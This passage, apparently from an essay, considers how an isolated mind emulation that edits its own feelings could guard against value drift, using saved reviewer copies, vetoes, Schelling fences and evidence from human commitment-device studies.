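If the current emulation decides when to wake the saved copy, it can consult the copy only when it expects approval. A copy restarted from the same file also doesn't remember earlier reviews, so the emulation could try one argument after another until one worked. If each new argument had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed about 64% of the time. The software should therefore wake the copy automatically, once for each proposed edit, and record the answer.

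The editing cycle saves a new copy before every edit. An early copy would be better at catching gradual drift, although the most recent one would be the easiest to talk to because it knows the most. Suppose each edit reduces care for the family by one point and a reviewer will tolerate a loss of five. The first copy would stop the sixth edit. If the reviewer were always the copy from three edits back, it would only ever see a loss of three points and would keep approving edits until no care was left. Murder-Gandhi makes the same mistake by judging each change against an even more recent version of himself.

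The saved copy's verdict also depends on what it sees. If it saw only the number of finished pages, it would probably approve nearly everything, and if it saw only the abandoned accounts, it might reject even harmless edits. It needs an automatic log and a sample of ordinary days that the current emulation didn't select. It also needs to know what the emulation has learned, because a copy that still believed in a disproved theorem would object to changes it would otherwise welcome. Above all, it should judge where all the edits together are leading, because the person who went into isolation would have accepted a little less boredom but was never asked about the changes that had built up by the eleventh year.

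Finally, there is the question of how much power to give the saved copy. If it can only advise, the emulation can easily ignore it, particularly if the emulation has come to regard its earlier self as sentimental. A veto would be effective, but it could prevent growth as well as drift. One compromise is to let the copy veto only changes to feelings and values, and not changes such as faster recall. Another is a veto that lasts a year, after which the emulation may propose the edit again. The delay would stop edits driven by a passing mood or craving, but an emulation whose values had changed lastingly could wait out the year.

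A reviewer also has its own interests, as Egan's Copy of Durham did. The mathematician's copy would learn that years had passed, that it had perhaps neglected people it remembers loving yesterday, and that the software would switch it off after it answered. It might approve or reject an edit based on which answer would keep it running longer. It might also be miserable, and waking it a hundred times would put someone through that a hundred times.

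### Several copies in discussion

Agreement among ten reviewers copied from the same file would mean little more than one reviewer's opinion, because they would have the same memories and mostly the same arguments. Copies saved in different years would have more to tell one another, but most of them would already have changed. If the emulation saved one copy before each of ten edits and let them vote, nine of the ten voters would have been edited.

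Discussion would also bring back group polarization, and the copies might compete over which was most devoted to the proof or most loyal to the family. But groups often catch errors that individuals miss, and groups with two opposed camps tend to moderate. It therefore seems best for each copy to write down its verdict before hearing the others, and for the group to include the first copy and the current emulation so that there is a real disagreement to discuss. This extrapolates from groups of strangers, since no experiment has used a group whose members share a childhood.

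### A fence on the slope

Undo and saved copies let an emulation reconsider an edit, while a fixed limit rules the edit out beforehand. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander proposes picking a dividing line in advance and binding oneself to it. The name comes from Schelling points, which are options that people settle on because they stand out. In his example, Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

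An arbitrary line can still give a person a reason to stop. If Alexander decides beforehand to stop playing a computer game at midnight, he can see that his choice is to stop then or give up the only line he was likely to respect, which probably means playing all night. He adds that a round number works best. At 12:01, 12:10 is a much less convincing place to stop. By the same reasoning, an emulation should find it easier to keep to "no edits to guilt" than to "guilt at no less than 87%".

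A later self may see the line as arbitrary and move it. Alexander accepts that a Gandhi at 95% would be eager to set up his own fence at 90%. The risk depends on how much the later self still fears the bottom of the slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mathematician would gain 10 from one more edit and originally counted losing all its care for its family as a loss of 1,000. At 95% of its original care, it counts that loss as 950, so it should refuse the edit if it sees even a 1.1% chance that crossing the line leads all the way down. At 5%, it counts the loss as only 50, and the chance would have to exceed 20%. A fence is therefore much more likely to hold near the top of the slope than near the bottom, because near the top even a slight worry is enough reason to refuse.

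If the mathematician crosses this limit, that is good evidence that it would cross others. So it would have little reason to trust the argument, which it might make, that crossing is safe because a new limit a little further on would hold.

This argument requires the emulation to reason well when it is tempted, and craving or self-justification could easily get in the way. The fence also needs enforcement, and a solitary emulation has no one like Gandhi's friend to provide it. It can use a software lock, but an emulation skilled at editing itself might rewrite the lock.

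### Commitment devices in people

People do bind themselves, with mixed results. In a 2006 study by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, a bank in the Philippines offered customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or amount they had chosen, and 28% accepted. After a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. In a 2010 study, also in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman let smokers deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered this contract were about three percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not.

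People are not especially good at designing their own limits. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people who set their own deadlines for a proofreading task did better than people with a single final deadline, but worse than people who had to meet evenly spaced ones. In a 2020 study by Anett John, savers chose their own penalty for missing deposits, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted, apparently because they had chosen penalties too small to stop them. An emulation that sets its own limits might choose ones that it expects will never constrain it.

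In all these studies, somebody else held the money or enforced the deadline. Savers could change their minds about saving but couldn't change the bank's rules. The participants also kept wanting the same thing, such as to stop smoking, and needed help resisting temptation. An emulation whose values have changed may no longer want the goal its limits were meant to protect. The human evidence therefore supports limits as a defence against craving much better than as a defence against changed values.

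### Locks that open and locks that don't

A removable limit could even make the forbidden edit more attractive. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some of 76 students that their government would definitely lower city speed limits, and told others that it would do so if a vote went as expected. Compared with students who heard of no such decision, the first group liked the idea of lower limits more and the second liked it less, though the differences were clear only among frequent drivers. In a second experiment with 258 Americans, a certain ban on using a phone while driving made people care less about doing so, while an uncertain ban made them care more. Resistance was about as strong when the ban had only a small chance of failing as when it had a reasonable chance.

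These were reactions to a government, measured once by questionnaire. People may not resent a rule they made for themselves, since most of what psychologists call reactance is resistance to other people. But after enough edits, the emulation might regard the self that made the rule as another person, and then a limit it knows how to bypass could be worse than one it can't.

The surest limit is for the designers to leave the function out of the editor before the isolation begins. The emulation might then come to accept its guilt as part of life, as people do. But the designers could be wrong, and an emulation that fell into unbearable grief would have no way to relieve it. Laurin and colleagues themselves suspect that people would not accept a restriction they found abhorrent. A limit that expired after ten years would be less harsh, but the emulation would know it was temporary and might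 spend those years looking forward to the edit.

It makes sense to have very few permanent limits and to keep them narrow. The best ones would probably protect the safeguards themselves by preventing the emulation from deleting its first copy, altering its log or stopping an edit from expiring. The emulation would still be free to change a good deal about itself, including its views.

### Matching devices to mechanisms

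The table assumes that edits expire, that the first copy reviews each edit, and that the emulation has limits it can't remove. Most entries are inferences, because only the effect of reversibility on self-justification has direct experimental support.

| Mechanism | Undo and expiry | Review by the first copy | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying a chosen edit | Probably weakened a little | Bypassed, because the copy has no later edits to defend | Unaffected for permitted edits |
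| Commitment to a failing edit | Weakened, since going back is the default | Weakened, if the copy has a veto | Can cap the number of repairs |
| Inferring values from past edits | Little effect, since the log still lists the edit | Weakened, because the copy still has the original feelings | A limit kept may help a little |
| Polarization through private thought | Unaffected | Weakened somewhat, though the copy shares the original leanings | Unaffected |
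| Habituation | Unaffected, unless an edit caused it | Noticed, but only if the copy also wakes on a schedule | Unaffected |
| Craving | Ordinary undo fails; expiry helps if the edit caused the craving | Weakened, if the copy has a veto | Weakened most, because the edit is unavailable |
| A changed judge | Ordinary undo fails; expiry restores the old judge for a time | Weakened most, if it is always the first copy | Weakened, if the limits predate the first edit |

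Undo and fixed limits act on edits, so they do little about changes that happen without one, such as getting used to the family's file. A saved copy that woke every year, even if the emulation had proposed no edits, would probably notice that the accounts had stopped. It could object, and perhaps write an account itself, but it couldn't make the mathematician care again without an edit.
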